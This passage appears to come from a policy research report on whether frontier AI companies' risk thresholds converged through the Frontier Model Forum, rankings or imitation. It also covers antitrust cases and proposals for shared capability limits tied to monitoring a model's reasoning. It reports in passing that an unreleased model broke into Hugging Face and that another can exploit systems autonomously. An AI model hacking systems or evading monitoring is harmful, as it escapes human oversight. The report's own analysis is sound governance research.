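Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the way the Forum selects its members could well explain the pattern. It admits companies that can build or deploy frontier models at scale and that have published guidelines on risk. These companies have the most reason to worry about biological weapons and the most staff to write long documents. Five of the six also have ties to METR, so METR's influence would explain the same figures about as well.

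Comparing the members with one another avoids some of this problem. If they had worked from a common draft, their biological thresholds should all share some phrases. In the May 2025 wordings, only a few pairs of members do. Microsoft and OpenAI both describe helping an expert "to develop a highly dangerous novel threat", but Microsoft probably took that from the table OpenAI had published in 2023. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both write "to significantly assist", which is ordinary English. No phrase of three words or more appears in all six thresholds. The stated baselines differ too, except that Amazon and Meta both use existing research and tools, an obvious choice. The members don't appear to have negotiated a shared text, though they may have agreed on an idea and written it up separately.

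### Acknowledgement

The Frontier Model Forum credits its biosafety brief to discussions among member firms and the wider biosafety community, and in a footnote it mentions people from universities, industry and government. This is the only open acknowledgement that competitors discussed where a biological threshold should be. The Forum doesn't date the discussions, so it is unclear whether they influenced the thresholds or only produced a summary of thresholds the companies had already chosen. Comparing the workshop dates with each member's drafts would probably show which happened.

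The brief's table of members' thresholds also needs care because it "only highlights thresholds where there is key consensus". METR quotes five chemical and biological scenarios from Meta's framework. The Forum's table includes the two about people of low or moderate skill and omits the three about highly skilled groups. Yet it includes Anthropic's, Microsoft's and OpenAI's thresholds for experts, so the filter is inconsistent. Any measure of similarity based on this table would rely partly on material that the Forum chose for being similar.

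The Forum also limited the purpose of the consensus. It warned that information alone may not get a novice past practical obstacles such as access to a laboratory, so it wanted developers to use the threshold mainly to decide on further assessment or safeguards, together with other thresholds. An agreement among six companies on when to look more closely is quite easy to reach and much weaker than an agreement on when to stop.

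### The consensus on cyberattacks

The Frontier Model Forum's main work on thresholds in 2026 is *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks*, published in February. Its other briefs that year covered topics such as the security of AI agents and testing in several languages. The cyber report reported an emerging consensus on two thresholds. A model reaches the first if it significantly helps people with limited expertise carry out sophisticated cyberattacks, and the second if it can carry out a whole attack by itself.

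The members' wordings, which the Forum prints in the same report, barely support the threshold for non-experts. Only Microsoft mentions a low-skilled attacker, and four of the six members don't mention skill. The wordings offer more support for automation. The members' tests also have little in common. The Forum lists nine public benchmarks that members cite in their reports on models, but only two are listed for more than one member.

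The Forum draws a parallel with other fields where frameworks have "coalesced around comparable capability thresholds", and links to the biosafety brief. It seems to have taken a description that fitted biology fairly well and applied it to cyberattacks, where it doesn't yet fit.

The Frontier Model Forum's consensus on cyber thresholds offers a rare chance to test for coordination in advance. If members' next cyber thresholds all mention low-skilled attackers and non-members' don't, the Forum will be a likely cause. The early evidence is mixed at best. By April 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had no cyber threshold, although its separate compliance framework did, so the consensus evidently didn't bind Anthropic to keep one in its main policy.

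This test may soon become less reliable. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, also from February 2026, reports that members had exchanged information under the 2025 agreement. The Forum had used the exchange to develop sets of test questions and guidance on risky model outputs, so similar test results from two members could simply reflect the same questions. It also planned to try sharing information with other frontier companies, which would make outsiders a poorer comparison group.

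### Why competitors would want a common threshold

A developer that adopts strict safeguards bears the burden alone. It may release a model late, turn away legitimate biologists or spend heavily on security, while everybody shares the benefit of a lower risk of catastrophe. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) describes the resulting temptation to leave that burden to others. The paper is mainly about preparing for accidents, but the argument applies to thresholds too.

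Suppose, with invented numbers, that safeguards cost a company 3 and that each company that adopts them reduces the danger by an amount worth 2 to every company. With two companies, the payoffs are:

| | The other adopts safeguards | The other doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **A company adopts safeguards** | 2 + 2 − 3 = 1 | 2 − 3 = −1 |
| **It doesn't** | 2 | 0 |

Each company is better off by 1 if it doesn't adopt safeguards, whatever the other does. Both therefore end up with 0, although both would get 1 if they adopted safeguards together. A common threshold could lead them both to adopt safeguards, provided each trusts the other to keep to it.

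In June 2025, the Forum similarly warned that a fixed standard of risk could "handicap development if other actors proceed with less stringent safeguards", and suggested that harmonised practices would help. Several members' frameworks already have clauses that depend on what competitors do.

Mengesha also describes experiments based on climate change, in which players must jointly invest enough to avoid a disaster. When the players don't know where the tipping point lies, cooperation collapses, even among people who want it and understand the stakes. Similarly, nobody knows how much help to novices would cause a biological catastrophe. Companies might therefore value an agreed threshold even if they had little evidence that it was in the right place.

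Competitors would gain from a shared lax threshold as well as a strict one. If the threshold were so high that no model reached it for years, none of them would have to pay for safeguards and none would look worse than its rivals. A regulator who establishes that companies coordinated still has to find out whether they were helping one another to be careful or to be lax.

### What a court would look for

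Competition lawyers have faced a similar problem for decades, because rivals that charge the same price may have agreed to do so or may each have responded to the same market. American courts do not treat parallel behaviour alone as proof of an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), customers accused regional telephone companies of agreeing to stay out of one another's territories. The companies had stayed out, but the Supreme Court rejected the complaint because each had an obvious reason to do so even without an agreement.

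Courts look for additional facts, which lawyers call "plus factors". In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema operator wrote to eight film distributors and asked them to impose minimum ticket prices on cinemas that showed their films later. Each distributor could see from the letter that the other seven had received it. They largely complied, and the Supreme Court allowed the inference that they had agreed, although there was no direct evidence that they had spoken to each other.

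The table applies the usual factors to the frameworks.

| Additional fact | Non-expert threshold | Structure of the frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| A motive to agree | Yes, because safeguards are costly | Weak, because headings are cheap |
| An opportunity to agree | Yes, for six of the eight developers | Yes, for six of the twelve |
| Behaviour that makes sense only if rivals do the same | Doubtful | No |
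| Details too similar to be accidental | No | Some, but the Seoul commitments could explain them |
| An invitation that others then accept | None known before the thresholds appeared | The Forum's brief of November 2024 |
| A sudden change by several companies | February 2025, but the Paris deadline explains it | The same |

Motive and opportunity are the easiest to find and the least informative, since most industries have both a trade association and costs that their members would like to share. Whether a company acted against its own interest matters more. A company would be foolish to bind itself to an expensive rule that its rivals ignored, so if it did, one might suspect that it had received assurances. But adopting the non-expert threshold alone was quite reasonable. The threshold leaves "significant" help undefined, so a company can adopt it without knowing when it will have to act.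 A company could also have wanted the threshold for its own reasons, such as keeping its Seoul promise, reassuring customers or preventing a massacre.

On this evidence, a court would probably not infer an agreement on the non-expert threshold. The case for an agreement on the frameworks' structure is a little stronger, because the November 2024 brief resembles the letter in *Interstate Circuit*. Members knew that the others had the brief, and three of them then published frameworks that fitted it. But the Seoul commitments provide an innocent explanation for the shared structure.

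A regulator can use the courts' method of testing for coordination but can't rely on their conclusions. Courts ask whether the evidence is strong enough to hold a company liable, whereas a regulator weighing the thresholds as evidence needs only a rough probability, and even a 20% chance of coordination would be worth taking into account. A company that watches its rivals and follows them without any understanding between them has also usually broken no competition law, so a court would group imitation with independent choice, although the two are very different to a regulator.

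### The lawsuit and the proposed waiver

In 2026 the question of coordination reached the courts, though over the pace of AI development, not biological thresholds. In July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

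*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that chatbot subscribers sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that their leaders had made an illegal agreement through their public support for slowing down. By the method above, similar public statements are only initial evidence of coordination, because the leaders may each have been frightened by the same models. But leaders can also use public statements to invite rivals to coordinate, so it would be very important to know whether the companies then changed their plans, and whether they did so only because they expected their rivals to follow.

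Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow talks on safety, while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts whom the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argued that fear of antitrust scrutiny may deter companies from testing jointly and sharing information even when the benefits can be demonstrated. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) also called for clearer protections.

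Companies that worry about antitrust law are less likely to agree on a common stopping point in a workshop, and less likely to leave a record if they do. The Forum's lack of public minutes is therefore weak evidence either way, although a lawsuit that reached the document disclosure stage could uncover some.

### Bargaining in public

In late November 2026, OpenAI began to openly propose what the subscribers accused it of arranging. Pachocki called for industry-wide limits on AI development (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Under his proposal, developers would commit not to cross each limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a specific milestone, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that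 labs agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability.

Pachocki's suggested yardstick was perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. A model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If it gives the *i*-th of *N* tokens a probability *pᵢ*, its log-perplexity is

−(ln *p₁* + ln *p₂* + … + ln *p_N*) / *N*

A lower figure means better prediction. Pachocki expected "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7.

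Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objected that the figures aren't comparable between companies, because Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two models predict a passage equally well, so the numerator is 91 for both. If one company splits the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 182, the first model scores 0.70, while the second scores 0.50 and appears to be far past the limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove this difference, but the companies would still have to agree on which text to use.

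Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's figures in return for OpenAI's and offered to collaborate on shared measures. But he thought the measure had serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. It covers only the first stage of training and leaves out reinforcement learning, in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit on it could therefore push companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, and they could game it.

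The two companies also described the plan differently. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, Pachocki called for an industry standard and wanted developers to "jointly endeavour" to establish norms. In Kaplan's summary, labs could "individually" use the measure and "each adopt" the limits. Competition law treats companies that act individually very differently from companies that act jointly, though Kaplan may not have had that in mind.

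This exchange suggests what coordinating on a threshold involves. The companies needed a common measure, data from both sides and a way to handle differences in how they build models, and by early December they had not agreed on the measure. No similar exchange from 2023 or 2024 has come to light for the biological thresholds, which have no common measure or baseline. If the companies had privately bargained over those thresholds, they would probably have produced something more precise than "significant" help to a novice. They could have reached a loose understanding that novices were the people to worry about through the Forum's workshops, without bargaining or anyone proposing a rule.

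## Whether published comparisons draw frameworks together

Published comparisons can make frameworks more alike even if the companies never talk to each other. If an analyst lists what three frameworks have in common, a fourth company might treat the list as a set of requirements when writing its own, and someone else might start grading frameworks and marking them down for missing items. The list then becomes a norm, perhaps without anyone intending it. Comparisons may have spread some headings in this way, but there is little sign that they changed the thresholds.

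### What rankings did to law schools

In *Rating the Rankings*, Espeland and Sauder (2009) studied how American law schools reacted to the *U.S. News & World Report* rankings. The magazine meant its rankings to reflect the quality of schools, but the schools changed themselves to suit the criteria. Many spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on brochures for potential respondents to the magazine's reputation survey, though one dean admitted throwing such brochures away unopened. Many also moved scholarship money from students in need to students with high test scores, because average scores counted towards the ranking. One college raised its share of alumni donors by giving new graduates a $5 sandwich voucher in return for a $1 donation.

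If comparisons affect AI companies in the same way, frameworks should change mostly on the points that the comparisons measure. Easy changes, such as a new heading, should come before changes that can delay a product, such as a lower threshold.

The pressure on AI companies is probably weaker than on law schools. A law school that drops in the rankings may lose applicants, but presumably few people choose a chatbot by its maker's safety framework. Law schools also face a single dominant ranking. Business schools have about half a dozen, and Espeland and Sauder think this gives business schools more freedom, because each can build its reputation around the ranking that suits it. AI companies are closer to business schools, since several groups grade them on different criteria.

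### Four editions of *Common Elements*

The first edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, published in August 2024, described the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. METR revised the document in November 2024 and again in March and December 2025. By March 2025 there were nine more frameworks, and METR used the components it had found in the first three as a checklist for the new ones. In the December edition, it also printed extracts from the EU's Code of Practice and California's SB 53 after the companies' passages on thresholds, so readers could compare industry practice directly with the law.

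The categories spread to other documents. METR's sample framework of August 2025 draws on *Common Elements*, though METR names the Code as the sample's main source. METR also recommends *Common Elements* as further reading in its template for smaller developers. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites it as an alternative way to divide a framework into parts. METR says it hopes its index of policies will encourage "dialogue, comparison, and critique", a much more modest aim than setting a standard. But a company that knew METR would soon check its framework for nine elements had an obvious reason to include all nine.

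Newcomers do not seem to have treated METR's list of common elements as compulsory. All three frameworks had capability thresholds in August 2024, but only nine of twelve did in 2025, so the newcomers made the group less uniform. This comparison is slightly biased against finding that the list had any influence. METR picked the elements because all three frameworks had them, so uniformity started at 100% and could not rise.

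A fairer comparison is between newcomers that published before the list existed and those that published after it. Naver and Magic published in June and July 2024. By METR's March 2025 count, their frameworks together had 12 of a possible 18 elements (67%), while those of the seven companies that published after August had 45 of a possible 63 (71%). Two companies are a very small comparison group, but if everyone had followed the checklist, the difference should have been bigger.

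The seven later companies also varied widely. Amazon, G42, Meta and Microsoft had eight or nine elements each, while Cohere and NVIDIA had three each. The four with high counts may have worked from METR's list, but they could also have worked from the Seoul commitments or the Frontier Model Forum's November 2024 brief. G42 also had direct advice from METR.

Between March and December 2025, METR's total for the twelve frameworks rose from 84 elements to 89, as METR credited six new elements and withdrew one. Four of the six belonged to Cohere, Meta and NVIDIA, and it isn't clear that these companies had changed their frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the study by SaferAI, records revisions only by xAI and Google DeepMind while it was under way. If the other frameworks stayed the same, METR was reading them more generously, and much of the increase came from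 that rather than from companies filling gaps.

### The first scores

The earliest scoring exercise came before most of the frameworks. Days after the British government published its 42 recommended practices in October 2023, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues scored six companies against them in a review for the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence. They gave two points for meeting a practice, one for possibly meeting it and none for failing. Anthropic came top with 82%. Google DeepMind and Microsoft got 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI lost marks mainly because they had not published a policy on responsible capability scaling, and the reviewers said publishing such policies was a particular priority.

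OpenAI published its framework less than two months later, and all the others had followed by February 2025. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already told the government that they were working on their policies. Anyone who credited the scores after a before-and-after comparison that left this out would mistake a company's existing plans for a response to criticism.

Microsoft had no scaling policy of its own in 2023, and its answer that year referred to the one OpenAI was preparing. When Microsoft later published a framework, its four-level biological scale matched OpenAI's level by level. Microsoft was evidently looking to OpenAI on this subject before either company had a framework. This makes it more likely that the scale came from OpenAI and less likely that a comparison by outsiders produced the match.

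Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues also noticed that all six companies met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, and suspected that the government had worded it too broadly. The same suspicion should apply to the three elements that METR found in all twelve frameworks, which may be common just because they are easy to meet.

### Grades that reward sameness and grades that don't

Alaga and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI proposed seven criteria and 21 indicators for grading frameworks from A to F. They argued that companies want to look responsible, so public grades could start a "race to the top", especially if companies regard the grades as legitimate. They also worried about "safety washing", in which a company makes its framework sound better than it is.

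The rubric proposed by Alaga and colleagues would not necessarily make frameworks more alike. One criterion is credibility, meaning how likely a framework is to keep risk acceptable if the company follows it. They say that credibility need not be related to current best practice. The ideal framework might, for example, forbid training any frontier model until someone can formally verify that it is safe, and it could earn an A for credibility while looking nothing like other companies' frameworks. A checklist drawn from existing frameworks does make them more alike, because a company scores well by including what its competitors include.

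This openness means that the rubric contains no sample commitments, and Alaga and colleagues admit that a company with a poor grade might therefore not know what to change. Graders who want quick improvement will be tempted to supply examples, which will tend to come from other companies.

The Future of Life Institute has a panel of experts grade companies against absolute standards about twice a year, so in principle one company can rise without pushing another down, unlike in law school rankings. The press still reports how the companies rank against each other. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta had risen from sixth place to fourth and that xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh.

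The table shows the panel's grades for safety frameworks alone, from the December 2025 and July 2026 indexes, beside the overall scores from SaferAI's study.

| Developer | SaferAI's score | Panel's grade, December 2025 | Panel's grade, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C+ |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | C− |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C+ | C |
| xAI | 16% | D+ | D |

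The five developers' grades ranged from D+ to C+ in December and from D to B− in July. Small changes mean little, because the panel's membership had changed slightly and companies had published new documents for legal reasons. Still, if grading were making frameworks more alike, the gap between the best and worst grades should not have widened.

The panel's advice is a better guide to whether companies respond. In December 2025, the reviewers told Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to make their thresholds more measurable. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute reported that the panel had given all three the same advice. Anthropic's grade had meanwhile risen, even though the reviewers criticised the company for weakening its commitment to pause. A company could reasonably conclude that it didn't need firmer thresholds to improve its grade.

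Companies have responded more readily when the change took little effort. The December index advised Meta to complete the institute's survey, and Meta did so for the next edition. The index grades companies partly on whether they take part in the survey, so Meta improved its standing partly by cooperating with the grader. This is a mild version of what the law schools did, though the answers may well have been useful. But xAI stopped submitting a survey in the same edition, so the incentive doesn't always work even when complying is easy.

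### What low scores do and don't show

SaferAI based its criteria on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which helps explain why the median score was only 18%. The six companies with all nine of METR's elements look identical on METR's checklist, but SaferAI scored their commitments from 18% to 34%.

This suggests that the frameworks' headings have spread further than their substance. It doesn't show that comparisons caused the headings to spread. Low scores alone also don't show that the frameworks differ, because twelve companies could all score 18% by making the same few promises.

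SaferAI's "peer ceiling" of 54% is the score a company could get by adopting all its peers' leading practices. The further this ceiling rises above the best company's score, the more the companies' strengths differ. For example, two companies that each fully met half the criteria would have a ceiling of 50% if they met the same half and 100% if they met opposite halves. The actual ceiling is 20 points above Anthropic's score.

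The gap is widest in risk governance, where the ceiling is 75% and the best company scored 49%. The arrangements that METR counts as accountability have little in common. G42 scored 90% for its risk management committee, Meta 25% and Amazon 10%, and the other nine companies scored zero. OpenAI scored 90% for its group of safety advisers, and NVIDIA led on building awareness of risk into daily work.

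Companies outside the leading five (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI) scored highest on 16 of the 65 criteria. If they had merely copied the leaders, they would not have beaten them so often. SaferAI's explanation is that smaller developers can make ambitious promises more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out.

SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute do not rate frameworks fully independently of each other. For the July 2026 index, the institute took its indicators for safety frameworks from SaferAI and drew on SaferAI's evidence, although its own panel chose the grades. If companies start writing their frameworks to score well, these shared indicators could make the frameworks more alike than two unrelated sets would.

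### xAI before and after

xAI is the most useful case for testing the effect, because it published a draft framework in February 2025, before METR's March comparison, and a final version in August, after it. The comparison showed that the draft lacked four of the nine elements: conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities, and accountability.

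| Part of the framework | Draft, February 2025 | Final version, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions for halting deployment | Missing | Present |
| Accountability arrangements | Missing | Present |
| How often to test | Present | Missing |
| Specific capability thresholds | Present | Removed |
| Outside testing of safeguards | Promised | No promise, though outside testers "may" see unredacted documents |
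| Notifying law enforcement | Immediately | xAI "may notify" them |

The first three rows are based on METR's two editions, and the last three on SaferAI's study. The framework improved by METR's count, from five elements to six, but SaferAI lowered its marks for outside testing, escalation and information sharing. A company that cared mainly about the checklist might well produce this result by adding the missing headings while loosening the promises under them.

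Other explanations fit at least as well. When companies turn a draft into a final policy, they often add a section on who is responsible. The EU's Code of Practice came out in July, a month before xAI's final version, and xAI signed the Code's safety chapter. METR's sample framework, which follows the Code, has provisions on who is responsible and on when a release may go ahead, so the Code could account for both of the elements xAI gained. METR may also have changed how it reads the frameworks, since it credited NVIDIA with two new elements in the same period.

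xAI had a more awkward motive for removing the thresholds, unrelated to anyone's comparison. It released Grok 4 in July 2025, and the model's results on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft. Keeping them would have meant admitting that a model already on sale had exceeded the company's own limits. xAI had also released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had promised to share test results.

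The graders disagreed about which thresholds xAI's framework still had. SaferAI said that xAI had removed its specific capability thresholds, METR still counted the framework as having them, and the Future of Life Institute praised its "quantitative thresholds". The disagreement probably comes from xAI's numerical limit on answers to restricted questions, which does not measure capability. A company trying to satisfy all three graders would have had trouble telling what they wanted.

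Google DeepMind's revision of September 2025 shows how much a checklist can miss. METR credited the framework with all nine elements both before and after the revision, but SaferAI marked the new version down on several criteria. The earlier version named three internal councils with a role in safety decisions, while the new one mentioned only an "appropriate governance function". The new version also dropped an example of what counted as a substantial acceleration of AI research, which was a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate.

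A cleaner test would use a recommendation that no company had already adopted and no new law required. One from SaferAI's study may suit this test, since all twelve companies scored zero on promising to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026. If several companies now make that promise in similar words, and regulators haven't demanded it, published comparisons will be the most likely cause.

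## Whether developers follow one another's revisions

Developers have changed their thresholds many times since 2023, which makes it possible to test whether the thresholds are similar because of imitation or shared evidence. If developers imitate one another, others should follow when a leading developer makes a change, whereas shared evidence should lead several developers to revise their thresholds after the same finding. Neither has happened often, because developers have mostly revised their thresholds for their own reasons. On persuasion and cyberattacks, different developers have made opposite changes.

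Developers had ample opportunity to follow one another's revisions. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's framework cites Anthropic's revision log and California compliance framework, as well as OpenAI's 2025 update.

### The changes and the stated reasons

The table lists the main changes and the reasons developers gave for them in their changelogs, frameworks and announcements. A dash means there is no known published reason.

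| Date | Document | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Biological threshold covers people with basic technical training | – |
| October 2024 | Anthropic 2.0 | Autonomous replication only prompts more testing; new threshold for AI research | Replication at the level first chosen didn't need stronger safeguards; automated research could outpace risk assessment |
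| February 2025 | Google DeepMind 2.0 | No threshold for autonomous replication | – |
| March 2025 | Anthropic 2.1 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | To clarify when models need more than current safeguards |
| April 2025 | OpenAI 2 | Persuasion dropped | Doesn't fit its definition of severe harm |
| August 2025 | xAI, final version | Specific capability thresholds removed | – |
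| September 2025 | Google DeepMind 3.0 | Harmful manipulation added | Builds on its own research into manipulation |
| February 2026 | Anthropic 3.0 | Cyberattacks dropped; novel and non-novel weapons separated | For the whole rewrite: one developer can't control the total risk |
| April 2026 | Anthropic 3.1 | More exact definition of a doubling in AI progress | Readers could take the old wording in two ways |
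| April 2026 | Google DeepMind 3.1 | Lower "tracked" levels for weapons and for models that might undermine human control | To capture significant risks below the critical levels |
| May 2026 | Anthropic 3.3 | New wording for novel weapons | To "better track the threat model of concern" |
| May 2026 | OpenAI's governance framework | Harmful manipulation covered, but with no defined level | To comply with the law |
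| July 2026 | Anthropic 3.4 | AI research threshold excludes cases where overall progress is steady or slowing | Steady progress may simply continue, not accelerate |
| 2026 | Naver 2.0 | Focus moves to managing services | – |

In their stated reasons, the developers don't mention a rival's threshold, but companies seldom admit to copying. More surprisingly, none of the developers cites a study of how much models help people. Many of Anthropic's reasons come from trying to use its own policy. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic extended its testing interval from three months to six, partly because its latest tests had run three days late and it didn't want to rush them. It also gave up its sixfold safety buffer because it couldn't confidently predict with its methods how far a model was from a threshold. Google DeepMind, which had the same buffer, had stopped testing at fixed multiples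 of computing by September 2025. It may have followed Anthropic or run into the same problem.

Anthropic's most important change for the non-expert threshold was to add people with basic technical training to its biological threshold, and it has stated no reason for doing so. The change came ten months after OpenAI had covered people with little skill, and five months after Google DeepMind had. Imitation would produce this order. The changelog in Anthropic's current policy describes only the most notable changes in version 2.0, and omits this one. Anthropic may have seen it as a clarification, since its 2023 wording already compared models with search engines and textbooks, which matter most to people who aren't experts.

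### Clauses that depend on competitors

Between October 2024 and April 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each said that their precautions might depend on what other developers did. This looks more like a revision that spread from one developer to another than most of the changes in the table do.

| | Anthropic, October 2024 | Google DeepMind, February 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
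| Trigger | A rival passes a threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Other developers don't adopt similar protocols | OpenAI confirms that a rival has a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards |
| What may change | The safeguards it requires | Whether it adopts its own protocols | The safeguards it requires |
| Conditions | Acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate | None | Don't meaningfully raise the overall risk, announce the change, and stay more protective than the rival |

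The dates suggest that the idea started with Anthropic and spread. But each of these documents was the developer's first major revision of its framework, so anything the three companies had learned since their first versions would have appeared within the same six months, whether or not they copied one another.

The wording shows little sign of copying. Anthropic refers to equivalent measures, Google DeepMind to similar protocols and OpenAI to comparable safeguards. Of the three, only OpenAI promises to stay more protective than its rival, and that promise would be hard to check. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, notes that the framework's sections on safeguards generally don't specify a level of assurance.

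A common motive explains the clauses about as well as imitation does. A company that promises to adopt safeguards even if its rivals don't will want a way out if a rival ignores the danger, and it can think of one without reading another company's policy. Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, already had a narrower exception that allowed for looser restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly. Anterola and colleagues treat the three companies' later statements as acknowledgements of the same coordination problem. Imitation may still have affected the timing, because OpenAI probably risked less criticism for adding an exception once two competitors had one.

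If the three companies had been copying one another, their clauses should have stayed close. Instead they have grown apart. In February 2026, Anthropic separated what it would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and said that it could not commit to the industry-wide recommendations alone. An appendix to its policy covers three situations:

- If Anthropic has a clear lead in building a highly capable model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
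- If all competitors with such models can make strong arguments of this kind, Anthropic will match or exceed their overall reduction in risk, and delay if necessary.
- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

Google DeepMind instead considers competitors' models in its ordinary release decisions. If similarly capable models with few safeguards are already public, it considers the extra risk from releasing its own model likely to be low. A careless competitor could therefore make it easier for Google DeepMind to release a model. Anthropic's promise to match better safeguards is an open commitment to imitate, and it could oblige Anthropic to do more if a competitor is careful, but it doesn't cover thresholds. OpenAI's late-2026 proposal for common limits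 would extend this kind of mutual dependence to capabilities.

### A change that three developers did share

In their first major revisions, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also stopped using autonomous replication as a threshold for stronger safeguards, in that order and within six months. Anthropic explained that it had originally wanted some threshold in place while it learned more about the threats, but had since decided that the abilities it first chose didn't call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI moved autonomous replication to a list of topics for further research.

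All three companies also ended up with a separate threshold for automated AI research, but in a different order. OpenAI's 2023 framework had already covered it within a broader category, model autonomy. Google DeepMind was the first of the three to give it its own threshold, in May 2024. Anthropic followed in October, and OpenAI made AI self-improvement one of its three tracked areas in April 2025. If the companies were following a leader, it wasn't always the same one. They could also have made the change after a year of watching models get better at research and engineering, or after talking to METR, which had advised two of them and tested models for all three.

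One detail is slightly better evidence of imitation. Anthropic's October 2024 policy defined a dramatic acceleration of AI research as twice the pace of 2018 to 2024. Four months later, Google DeepMind gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantial acceleration. The match is still weak evidence, because doubling is an obvious choice and the two companies chose different starting years. Google DeepMind dropped its example in September 2025, while Anthropic kept its figure and has tried to define it in three revisions since. By version 3.1, Anthropic had settled on twice the progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of researchers. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, twice the progress means two years' growth in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

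### Persuasion

OpenAI's 2023 framework tracked four dangers, including persuasion. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced a "sharper focus on the specific risks that matter most". OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion because, it said, persuasion didn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm. Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, pointing out that OpenAI's old critical level described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Such a model seems capable of causing severe harm.

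Five months later, Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation rather than following OpenAI. Its threshold also requires severe harm, so the two companies were applying similar standards but disagreed about whether persuasion could meet them. The EU's Code of Practice, published in between, named harmful manipulation, which may be why Google DeepMind acted when it did.

OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026, in the governance framework it wrote for California and Europe. Google DeepMind had warned that its manipulation threshold was "subject to further research, and may be substantially changed over time". OpenAI's framework uses the same eleven words, without the comma. The two sentences share 9 of their 27 distinct three-word sequences, a score of 33%. OpenAI probably took the caveat from Google DeepMind, or both took it from a common source.

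But OpenAI didn't adopt the threshold that the caveat was about. It defines no level of manipulative ability, and says that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The two companies still disagree about how to deal with manipulation, although comparing only their headings and wording would suggest that OpenAI had followed Google DeepMind.

### Cyberattacks

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy stopped covering cyberattacks in February 2026. The company's compliance framework still had two cyber levels, so Anthropic had partly moved the subject to another document.

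OpenAI and Google DeepMind kept their cyber thresholds, so neither followed Anthropic. In April, Google DeepMind also raised the security it recommends for models that reach its threshold, to guard against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

OpenAI's findings that summer tested whether evidence would lead several developers to make revisions at once. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded on 1 September that the model had reached the threshold. Given suitable tools and access, Astra could find new flaws in many well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. Another of OpenAI's unreleased models had already broken into Hugging Face.

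Yet on 2 December Anthropic's latest policy was still version 3.4, from July, which has no cyber threshold. A model crossing a threshold is a fairly good reason for a company without one to set one, but Anthropic may have thought that its compliance framework was enough. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had no obvious need to move their thresholds, because a model crossing a threshold doesn't show that the threshold is in the wrong place.

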